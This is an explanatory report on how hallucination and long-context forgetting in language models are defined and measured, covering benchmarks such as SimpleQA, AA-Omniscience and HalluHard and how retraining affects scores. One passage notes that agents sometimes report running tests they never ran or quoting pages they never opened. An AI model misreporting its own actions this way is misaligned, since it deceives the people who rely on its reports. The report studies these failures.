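# Hallucination and long-context forgetting in language models: how they are measured and whether further training reduces them

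## Hallucination, forgetting and how models are trained and released

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each time estimating which piece is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on language models. So do agents, in which a model uses tools such as a web browser or a command line over many steps to finish a task. These systems have two well-known failures: they may state something false as though it were true (hallucination), or fail to use material from earlier in a long document or conversation (context forgetting). Companies publish test scores for both, but they often retrain a model after its first release, so a published score may not apply to the current version.

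### What counts as a hallucination

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements" that language models generate. Other researchers define the term differently, partly because its meaning has changed. Early work on text generation used it for output that was unfaithful to a source, such as a summary containing a detail that was not in the article. Once people began asking models questions without supplying a source, researchers extended the term to output that contradicts real-world facts, and some now include failures to follow instructions and faulty logic.

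Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. The team also surveyed 24 first authors, of whom 23 thought the field should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty and four said they had done so in their own work.

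A hallucination can be defined as a statement that a model presents as true but that is false or unsupported by its sources. This definition covers both historical uses of the term and excludes honest expressions of doubt. A model that declines to answer or says it does not know has abstained.

A factual error is a hallucination that conflicts with real-world facts. OpenAI researchers, including Adam Tauman Kalai, asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. It gave three different titles, all wrong, and then three wrong dates for his birthday.

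An unfaithful answer conflicts with the text the model was working from, or adds something that the text does not contain. If a lease requires 60 days' notice and a model's summary says 30, the lease alone is enough to show the error. A faithful answer can still be factually wrong, as when a model summarises an article and repeats its wrong date. If the model silently corrected the date, the summary would be factually right but unfaithful to the article. A grader, the person or model that marks the answers, therefore has to know whether to check them against the source text or against the facts.

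### Why a model gets a fact wrong

A model may give the same wrong answer because it never stored a fact or because it stored the fact but failed to produce it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test to distinguish these causes, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the band Oasis playing its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the article's text up to just before the answer and had it finish the sentence or answer a question placed there. This imitates how the fact probably appeared in training. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article, two in the article's direction (where did Oasis first play?) and two in reverse (which band first played at the Boardwalk?). A model had to answer each of the four correctly in most of its gradable attempts.

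Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, among the strongest models in the study, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. When they answered straight away, they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of the facts they had stored. When they could reason first, they failed on 11 or 12%. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages but directly recalled only 63.3% of those, compared with 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-visited fifth. Small models often hadn't stored the facts at all, and the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of them.

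Calderon and colleagues conclude that developers should change the first stage of training to fix missing facts, and the later stages to fix failed recall. If so, a company could remove some factual errors without teaching its model new facts. Wikipedia is a favourable case, however, because developers are likely to give it priority in training. Models may well store a smaller share of the facts in local news or equipment manuals.

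Kim and colleagues use a test that takes less work. They ask the same question in other words, or with different instructions or sampling settings, and look for any correct answer. If they find one, they count the knowledge as accessible and call the error a semantic illusion. If they find none, and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. About ten rewordings are enough for stable labels. The rule is lenient because one lucky guess counts as knowledge, whereas Calderon and colleagues require a majority of answers to be correct. Further rewordings can only turn confabulations into semantic illusions, so the number of confabulations is an upper limit on how much knowledge is inaccessible.

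Some errors come from false beliefs the model has learned well. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) cite a test on which models repeat common human misconceptions. Better calibration, meaning a closer match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, does not correct such beliefs. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), better calibration can suppress false output without making the model better at the task.

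Agents also make false claims about their own tools and actions. An agent may report that a program passed its tests when it never ran them, or quote a web page that it never opened. These errors have little to do with stored knowledge, because the claims are about events in the current session, long after training ended. Such claims can be checked against the session's log. *HalluClear* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes a closely related case in which an agent copied a web address, then made one up after the summary of its history left the address out.

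### The context window and two ways to forget

That invented address began as a case of forgetting, which is easier to understand if you know that models process text in tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that 100 tokens are about 75 English words, though the count for the same text varies with the model and the language.

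The context window is the most text, measured in tokens, that a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the text used in training. Instructions, earlier messages, documents, tool results and the answer in progress all share the window. Anthropic's current Claude models have windows of a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words, but the limit also depends on the product. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a window of 500,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.8 in chat and a million in Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

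Models can fail to use information that is inside their context window. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* uses the term "context rot" for the decline in recall as the window fills, and says the decline is gradual and occurs in all models, but is steeper in some. It offers two explanations. The first is that the standard design relates every token to every other, so a thousand tokens make a million pairs and a million tokens make a trillion, which stretches the model's capacity to keep track of them. The second is that training text tends to contain more short sequences than long ones, so models get less practice at connecting distant passages. The first explanation applies less directly to some newer designs. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compress earlier text, and some of their layers use only selected parts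 of it.

Information can also leave the window. Anthropic's programming interface returns an error if the input is too long, rather than silently removing part of it. A chat application may instead drop the oldest messages first, or use compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the session with a summary. Anthropic warns that an overly aggressive summary can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later. The harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and memory, often controls what is dropped or summarized.

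Further training might teach a model to use a full window better or to write better summaries, but it cannot restore a paragraph that the harness has deleted, unless the harness keeps a copy for the model to look up.

### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict each next token in an enormous quantity of text. This process adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. DeepSeek pretrained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens and the larger V4-Pro on 33 trillion, starting with sequences of about 4,000 tokens and extending them in steps to a million. Nothing in this stage labels sentences as true or false. A model can learn spelling from its regular patterns, but arbitrary facts such as a stranger's birthday follow no pattern, and OpenAI traces many factual errors to such facts.

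Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. It often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. For V4, DeepSeek prepared separate sets of examples for fields such as mathematics and coding.

Preference training targets qualities that no simple rule can check, such as whether an explanation is clear. Conventionally, people judge many answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments as a single score, and the main model learns to write answers that score well. For V4, DeepSeek dropped the separate scoring model. The model being trained grades answers itself against written criteria, with a small set of human judgments as a guide.

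That last step is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and becomes more likely to repeat whatever was rewarded. In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The choice of reward matters a good deal for hallucination, because a model rewarded only for correct answers is never rewarded for answering "I don't know".

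Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the output of others, its teachers. DeepSeek used more than ten specialist teachers for V4. The student generated its own answers, and training adjusted its probabilities at each token to be closer to the teachers', combining their separate skills in one model.

### Previews, official releases and dated updates

Training produces a series of checkpoints, each a saved version of the model's weights. A company picks one to release and may replace it later. A preview is a version for early use that the company may still change. General availability (GA) is the release the company declares official and supports for production, meaning everyday use in real products. A dated update is a later checkpoint, usually with the date in its name.

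Companies use these labels differently. Google sorts its Gemini models into stable, preview, latest and experimental versions, and says only that stable models "usually don't change". In *Experimental models*, Google warned in 2025 that it could swap one experimental model for another without notice and that some might never become stable.

DeepSeek V4 went from preview to official release to an updated successor in under six months. DeepSeek released previews of V4-Pro and V4-Flash on 24 April 2026 (DeepSeek, 2026). It released the official V4-Flash on 31 July (Caixin, *DeepSeek Releases Official V4-Flash Model as China’s AI Race Intensifies*, 2026) and the official V4-Pro on 13 August. It then released a successor, V4.1-Flash, on 10 September and updated it on 17 October as V4.1-Flash-1017.

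Even when the release dates are known, it can be hard to tell which checkpoint a person was using. Microsoft's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (2026) presents the July model as the official release that replaced the preview. TechNode's *DeepSeek puts V4-Flash API into public beta* (2026) describes it as the formal version in public beta, available only through the API, while DeepSeek's app and website kept their existing models. When V4-Pro left preview two weeks later, DeepSeek (2026) did not change the model names in its API, so a program that requested V4-Pro in July and again in late August would have reached different weights under the same name.

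These releases are unusually helpful for judging the effects of retraining, since the official versions kept the size and architecture of the previews. TechNode reports that DeepSeek retrained V4-Flash. For V4-Pro, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed* lists the new training data and methods as undisclosed. Outsiders can compare behaviour before and after retraining but cannot trace a difference to a particular stage of training.

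A published hallucination rate or long-context score therefore raises three questions: what the test counted as a failure, whether a figure from a preview still holds for the checkpoint now in production, and whether retraining a model makes the failures themselves rarer or only improves its score.

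## What a hallucination rate counts

The simplest tests for factual errors use short questions with a single correct answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions that annotators wrote for OpenAI. A typical question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" Another language model compares each reply with the answer key and marks it correct, wrong or declined.

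Researchers can compute several scores from those three counts, and they call more than one of them the "hallucination rate". OpenAI divides the number of wrong answers by the number of all questions, while Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, divides it by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. A model with a 75% rate by OpenAI's method can have a 99% rate by Artificial Analysis's method.

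### Five scores from the same replies

OpenAI published SimpleQA results for two of its smaller models. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The table applies five common formulas to these figures. C is the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong ones, D the number of declined questions and N the total number of questions. P is the number of partly correct answers, a grade that some tests use but SimpleQA does not.

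| Score | Formula | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | C / N | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | W / N | 75% | 26% |
| Wrong answers, share of attempts | W / (C + P + W) | 76% | 54% |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | W / (W + P + D) | 99% | 33% |
| Net score | 100 × (C − W) / N | −51 | −4 |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Guessing can raise accuracy because some guesses are right and wrong answers aren't penalized. Subtracting just a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

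The 99% for o4-mini covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly. On almost all of those, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Across all the questions, it gave a wrong answer 75% of the time.

A hallucination rate calculated only over attempted questions can hide large differences in how often models guess. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on a corrected version of SimpleQA. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 99% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 attempted 36%, but both were wrong on roughly 45% of their attempts. The AA-Omniscience formula, which divides wrong answers by all questions not answered correctly, gives about 98% for Gemini and 20% for Claude on the same results.

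Many published SimpleQA results are F-scores, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. This equals twice the number of correct answers divided by the sum of the total number of questions and the number attempted. The F-score is 24% for o4-mini and 30% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. It still rewards a lot of guessing, because a model at 30% can raise its score by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 15%.

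Wei and colleagues describe getting around this by subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer. With a penalty of nine points, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempts are correct, and none of the models they tested in 2024 managed that. The net score uses a penalty of one point, so a model needs to be right more often than wrong to score above zero.

### How AA-Omniscience works

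Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a test built around the net score, in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded unclear ones. For example, it discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation had last changed because the answer depended on one particular source. The company also tried the questions on models from several laboratories to make sure the final set was hard.

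This method makes it easy to add questions, but Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's wording might favour models from the same family. The questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries.

Models answer from memory, without web search or other tools. The prompt tells them to admit when they do not know, because that is better than a wrong answer. A low hallucination rate therefore depends partly on how well a model follows this instruction. Few people include such an instruction in their own questions, and a model may guess more often without it.

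The grader marks each answer correct, partly correct, wrong or declined. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, the answer key gives 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of 25 is partly correct, 28.0 is wrong, and a reply that the model is not certain without checking a source counts as declined. Some of the distinctions are small. In one example from the grader's instructions, "1.5" is wrong because the key is software version 1.5.0. Marking that answer partly correct would have lowered the hallucination rate instead of raising it.

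Artificial Analysis published 600 of the original questions and kept the other 5,400 private, so that developers could not train their models on the whole test. It chose the public questions to match the full set in topics and difficulty. They are enough for an overall score but too few for reliable results on a single topic.

Neither the net score nor the hallucination rate is a good measure on its own for a model that declines nearly every question. A model that declined every question would score zero on both. That net score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models tested at launch, though none of them came close to declining everything. By September 2026, the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion weights, which can avoid errors by seldom answering.

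### The November 2026 leaderboard

Large models also differ in how they trade off knowledge and caution. On 1 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. Artificial Analysis reports two headline figures for each model, and the others can be calculated from the formulas.

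| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Accuracy | 68% | about 59% (derived) |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% (derived) | 11% |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | about 22% (derived) | under 5% (derived) |
| Partly correct or declined | about 10% (derived) | about 37% (derived) |

Fable's accuracy is 68% and its net score, which is accuracy minus wrong answers, is 46, so it answered 22% of all questions wrongly. Dividing that by the 32% of questions it did not answer correctly gives a hallucination rate of 69%. Carbon's wrong answers must equal 11% of the questions it did not answer correctly, and its accuracy minus its wrong answers must equal 54. Only an accuracy of about 59% meets both conditions. Because the published figures are whole numbers, Fable's true rate could be between about 65% and 73%.

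Fable answered more questions correctly than Carbon, but it also gave nearly five times as many wrong answers. Whether that makes it worse depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version of the test could halve the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable would then score 57 and Carbon about 56, which is too small a difference to show which is better. A lawyer looking up a filing deadline might want a penalty much larger than one point, while someone collecting ideas to check later might want a smaller one.

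Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) nevertheless calls Carbon, another Google model, the least likely to hallucinate, citing its net score of 54. The article also takes that score as a sign that the best models are far from reliable, but Carbon fell short of 100 mostly because it declined some questions or answered them only in part.

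A model can have a higher net score than its predecessor and also a higher hallucination rate. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on AA-Omniscience than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate was also 14 points higher, at 50%.

Some leaderboard entries also combine results from more than one model. Fable 5.1's label includes "default fallback", meaning that a different model can handle some questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the earlier Claude Fable 5 sent 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions to Claude Opus 4.8.

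### Why the rate is not the risk in everyday use

TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a hallucination rate of 91% on AA-Omniscience, and warned that this did not mean 91% of its answers were false. The share of all questions that a model gets wrong is its hallucination rate multiplied by the share it does not answer correctly. At a rate of 91%, a model that answered half the questions correctly would get about 46% of all questions wrong, while one that answered 95% correctly would get fewer than 5% wrong.

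The questions on these tests are usually harder than people's everyday questions, because testers pick ones that models get wrong. SimpleQA's annotators kept a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI models was wrong. For its Parametric test, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) started with questions that reflected the interests of many users, then kept only those that were difficult for models. A rate on such a test is useful for comparing models, but it does not show how often they answer ordinary questions falsely.

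Many chatbots can also search the web. When Haas and colleagues let models use tools on SimpleQA Verified, the scores were nearly perfect. The short-answer tests forbid tools because they are meant to measure what a model remembers.

These tests miss some risks of everyday use. SimpleQA avoids questions whose answers change over time, but people often ask about current rules, prices and officials. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The chatbots usually answered correctly, according to *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a report on the study by the Turkish news outlet TRT Haber. But on 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots answered the same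 question correctly on some days and wrongly on others.

A long reply may also contain dozens of claims, any of which could be false. Wei and colleagues left open whether models that do well on short questions also write more accurate long answers.

### When the test changes and the model does not

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced AA-Omniscience with version 1.1, and most models' scores fell. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company cut the test to 3,000 questions by removing the 600 it had published earlier and others so easy that they no longer distinguished current models. It also added new questions and rewrote some that were ambiguous or contained errors. The company attributes the lower scores to the new set of questions, not to any decline in the models, and warns against comparing results from the two versions.

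A made-up example shows why removing easy questions has this effect. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 25 wrong and declines 15, for a net score of 35. If the testers remove 20 of the questions it got right, it has 40 correct and 25 wrong out of 80, and its net score drops to 19. Its hallucination rate stays at 62.5% (25 of 40), because the formula leaves out correct answers.

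The actual revision also added and corrected questions, so its effects were less uniform. Claude Fable 5.1's net score rose from 43 in September to 46 in November, and its accuracy from 67% to 68%. The new and corrected questions may have suited it better. The grader also changed, from a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash in the original paper to GPT-5.6 Luna in version 1.1. A change of a few points between the two versions is therefore not evidence that a model has improved or declined.

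The company also published some questions from the new version. When it launched version 1.1, it compared 86 models on the public and private parts and found an average difference of only 0.2 points. This shows that the public questions are a fair sample of the test, but it cannot show whether developers will train on them, since the questions had only just come out.

### Errors in the answer key

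A model's correct answer can be marked wrong because the answer key is wrong. To estimate how often the key is wrong, Wei and colleagues had another annotator answer 1,000 of the SimpleQA questions. After excluding mistakes by the grader and the annotator, they found problems with 2.8% of the questions and estimated an error rate of about 3% for the whole test. One question's answer key gave a single year in which an exhibition had shown John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but there were two such years.

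Haas and colleagues found other problems with the test and cut it from 4,326 questions to 1,000 to create SimpleQA Verified. Many questions were near-duplicates, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The team also removed questions with conflicting sources, questions whose source websites had opted out of AI training or related uses, and some questions on over-represented topics.

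The team recorded Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score after each step, which shows how much a score can change while the model stays the same. Resolving or removing conflicts between sources raised it from 54.0 to 56.5. Accepting a range of values for numerical answers raised it to 58.4. Under the old rule, the grader had marked a model wrong for answering that Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,532 visitors in 2018, when the answer key had 2,111,578. The team then dropped 73 questions that all the leading models it checked had answered correctly, and the score fell to 55.6.

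Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. A 3% error rate in the key has little effect on the score of a model that gets 75% of the questions wrong. But Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to fewer than 5% of the questions on AA-Omniscience. If that test's key had as many errors as SimpleQA's, they could account for a large part of Carbon's apparent hallucinations.

Graders also need a rule for replies that express doubt. The instructions for SimpleQA Verified treat a reply as declined if it offers several possible answers without choosing one. If a model gives a wrong answer but says it needs checking, the grader still counts it as wrong, so it can add as much to a hallucination rate as a wrong answer stated with confidence.

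### Scoring how confident a model says it is

Researchers can distinguish doubt from confidence by asking a model to state its confidence in each answer as a percentage. If the model is well calibrated, about 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence will be correct. Wei and colleagues found that the models they tested consistently overstated their confidence. They also asked the models each question 100 times and measured how often the most common answer came up. For OpenAI's o1-preview, that frequency was close to the chance that the answer was correct, so how often a model repeats an answer can indicate how likely it is to be right, even when its stated confidence is unreliable.

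Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, turn stated confidence into a single score, the Behavioral Alignment Score. They imagine a user who accepts an answer only if the model's confidence is at least some threshold t. An accepted answer earns one point if it is correct and loses t/(1 − t) points if it is wrong, while a rejected answer scores zero. The penalty is one point for a user who requires 50% confidence, as in the net score, and nine points for a user who requires 90%. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the score for an answer with stated confidence s:

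- for a correct answer, s
- for a wrong answer, s + ln(1 − s)

A model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. At 99% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.99 points and a wrong one loses about 3.6. A model that is right 60% of the time therefore averages about 0.23 points per question if it always states 60% confidence, and about −0.85 if it always states 99%.

All 12 models in the study scored below zero on SimpleQA, from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o-mini. They would have done better by stating zero confidence every time. Most of these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

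BAS can differ widely between models with similar expected calibration error, a more common measure of the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On SimpleQA, expected calibration error was about 68% for Llama 3.3 and 69% for Mistral Medium, but their BAS scores were −2.97 and −1.26. Llama had given more of its wrong answers with almost complete confidence.

BAS also depends heavily on how researchers ask a model for its confidence. When Wu and colleagues had Llama 3.3 list three possible answers with a probability for each, and took the most probable one, its score rose from −2.97 to −0.25, with little change in accuracy. In a separate experiment, they used other questions to measure how far Llama's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy, then adjusted its percentages to match. This raised its score to 0.02 without changing any of its answers. The score was still close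 to zero because Llama answered only about a fifth of the questions correctly, so its adjusted confidence was low.

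## Checking long answers and citations

Many chatbot requests, such as summarizing a contract or explaining a medical guideline, have no single correct answer. So researchers usually split the reply into separate claims and check each one. They then report either the share of claims that are wrong or the share of replies that contain an error, which can be several times higher.

### Splitting a reply into claims

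The sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" makes three claims about where Curie was born, when she was born, and how many Nobel Prizes she won. If a model wrote 1876 instead of 1867, a grader marking whole sentences would call the sentence false, while a grader marking claims would find one false claim out of three.

The method goes back to FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. It breaks a text into small facts and calculates how many the evidence supports (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, *KGHaluBench*, 2026). LongFact, a 2024 test, added SAFE, an automatic grader that searches the web for evidence. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes its steps. A language model extracts the claims and rewords each one to make sense on its own. For each claim, the model writes a Google query, reads the excerpts in the search results and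 uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

The strongest models now make few errors on these tests. In OpenAI's 2025 chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, gpt-5-thinking got about 1% or fewer of its claims wrong on FActScore and on both parts of LongFact. Fan and colleagues point out that such tests often ask about topics that many websites cover in detail.

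### Errors per claim and errors per response

When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it reported how many claims and how many responses contained factual errors. It took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had another model, with web access, check the replies (*Update to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). According to the website Aigazine, the checks found errors in 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims and 5.8% of its responses.

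OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), gives a slightly higher figure for responses. When the model could search the web, 6.1% of its answers had at least one error, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI advertised this as a 30% reduction. Without search, the rate fell only from 12.7% to 12.0%.

If each claim has the same chance p of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance that a response with n claims contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.8% and 5.8% of responses contain at least one error, this implies about seven claims per response.

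This is a rough estimate, because the two rates measure different things. OpenAI's claim rate includes any factual error, while its response rate includes only responses with a major one. Errors also tend to cluster. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get the birthplace, career and awards wrong in one response. Suppose 100 responses contain ten claims each, and ten of the 1,000 claims are wrong. The claim rate is 1% however the errors are distributed, but the response rate is 10% if they fall in ten different responses and 1% if they all fall in one.

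An earlier chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, also gives the average number of correct claims per response, so it can be used to test the assumption of independence. The fourth column below shows the formula's results for the chart's figures, assuming every response is of average length.

| Model | Wrong claims | Correct claims per response | Responses with any error, if errors were independent (derived) | Responses with a major error |
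|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.2 | 29% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 70% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 5.9 | 48% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 | 66% | 20.6% |

Far fewer responses had a major error than the formula predicts would have an error of any kind. Some of the gap must come from minor errors, which are included only in the prediction, and some from clustering of errors and differences in response length. The chart does not show how much each contributes.

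The relation between the two rates can also change between reports. In this chart, gpt-5-thinking got 4.5% of claims wrong and made a major error in 4.8% of responses. Aigazine's figures for GPT-5 Thinking, taken from the GPT-5.2 system card, are 1.1% and 7.3%, so the error rate per claim fell by about three quarters while the rate per response rose by about half. OpenAI warns that its comparisons use the latest versions of older models and may differ slightly from earlier results. Such large changes in opposite directions suggest that the prompts or the grading also changed.

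Shorter answers lower the response rate even if the claims are no more reliable. If 1% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, a reply with 20 claims has an 18% chance of containing an error, compared with 5% for a reply with five. A developer could therefore improve the response rate by training a model to write less. Conversely, a model can lower the claim rate by adding obviously true statements.

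In OpenAI's earlier chart, gpt-5-main made about 6.5 claims per response and GPT-4o about 7.8. Shorter answers may explain part of why fewer of gpt-5-main's responses contained errors, but not all of it, because its individual claims were also wrong less often.

### How HalluHard checks citations

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to be difficult even for models that can search the web. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each in law, research and medicine, and 200 in programming. Most of the legal questions come from an existing set, and a model wrote another 50 based on past California bar exams. The research questions draw on the abstracts of scientific papers, half with 5 to 30 citations and half with more than 1,000. The medical questions draw on published guidelines, such as those NICE issues in England. Experts in each field reviewed the questions.

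Each question starts a conversation. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time, so the model being tested gives three answers. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources in the text for factual claims.

In law, research and medicine, the grader checks whether the cited source exists and matches the citation, then whether it supports what the model wrote. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper to support its claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", which the test avoids.

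The grader runs on GPT-5-mini. It can search up to five times for each claim and open web pages and PDF files instead of relying on excerpts. It then selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, and judges the claim against them. If it cannot decide, it passes the claim to a model that can search the web itself.

Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the grader looks for packages, imports and functions that do not exist. For example, a model might call read_jsonl from pandas, a Python library that has no such function. A single invention of this kind is enough for the grader to count the whole response as a hallucination. HalluHard's overall average therefore combines a rate per claim in three fields with a rate per response in programming.

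### The results of February 2026

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three fields with citations and checked up to five claims per response, for a maximum of 1,500 per field. They used all 200 programming questions. The table gives hallucination rates for the two models they tested both with and without web search.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
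|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5, mostly because of large improvements in research and medicine. But the rate rose slightly for Claude in programming and for GPT-5.2 in law.

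HalluHard mainly measures whether answers are faithful to the sources they cite, so the share of false statements may be far below the 84% rate. A true statement fails if its citation has the wrong year or page number, and a model without search has to cite from memory. A statement also fails if the source supports only part of it.

This helps explain the difference between two results for GPT-5.2 Thinking in law. OpenAI measured a hallucination rate below 1% for the model with web browsing on legal and regulatory prompts from ChatGPT, while HalluHard measured a rate of 35.6% for the model with search. OpenAI used prompts typical of its users and looked for factual errors, whereas HalluHard used questions chosen to be hard and checked every detail of the citations.

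Search was better at preventing invented sources than at making models report real ones correctly. Fan and colleagues found that, on the research questions, search cut Claude Opus 4.5's reference errors (invented sources) from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims, and its content errors (misreported sources) from 83.9% to 29.5%.

The two rates overlap because, for legal cases, the grader must count every claim whose reference fails as a content error. Fan and colleagues describe the instructions for research as similar. Subtracting the reference-failure rate from the content-error rate therefore estimates how often a model cited a real source that did not support its claim.

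| Research questions | Reference errors | Content errors | Real source, unsupported claim (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | about 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | about 23% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | about 46% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | about 45% |

On this estimate, search halved the problem for Claude but barely reduced it for GPT-5.2, whose content errors fell only because it invented fewer sources. The models' choice of sources may partly explain the difference. Claude cited more encyclopedia-type pages, while GPT-5.2 more often found research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so GPT-5.2 may have cited papers after seeing little more than a title and an excerpt. If so, Claude's advantage comes partly from citing pages it could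 read, and GPT-5.2 might improve a good deal with a tool that opens PDFs.

Larger models had lower rates. Without search, the average was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. More reasoning had mixed effects. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with reasoning switched off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting, though it cited nearly 50% more sources at high effort than at low effort.

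Hallucination rates rose over the three turns in the fields with citations. Depending on the model, between about 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer to a research question reappeared later in the conversation. The rate fell in programming, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower, such as a request to fix one function.

Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions to see when they decline to answer. Some questions were about obscure but real artworks and papers, and others were about works the team had made up. The models tended to decline questions about the invented works and guess about the obscure real ones. The researchers suggest that a model has usually seen some trace of a real work, which makes it more likely to guess. Testing a model only on made-up names could therefore overstate its tendency to decline rather than guess.

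All these models date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones. The rates are more useful as evidence about which errors search removes than as a guide to the products on sale in late 2026.

### Summaries and harder documents

Summaries are easier to check than open-ended answers, because the grader already has the source. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, has run a public summarisation leaderboard since 2023. The company gives each model an article and asks for a short summary that uses only information in the article.

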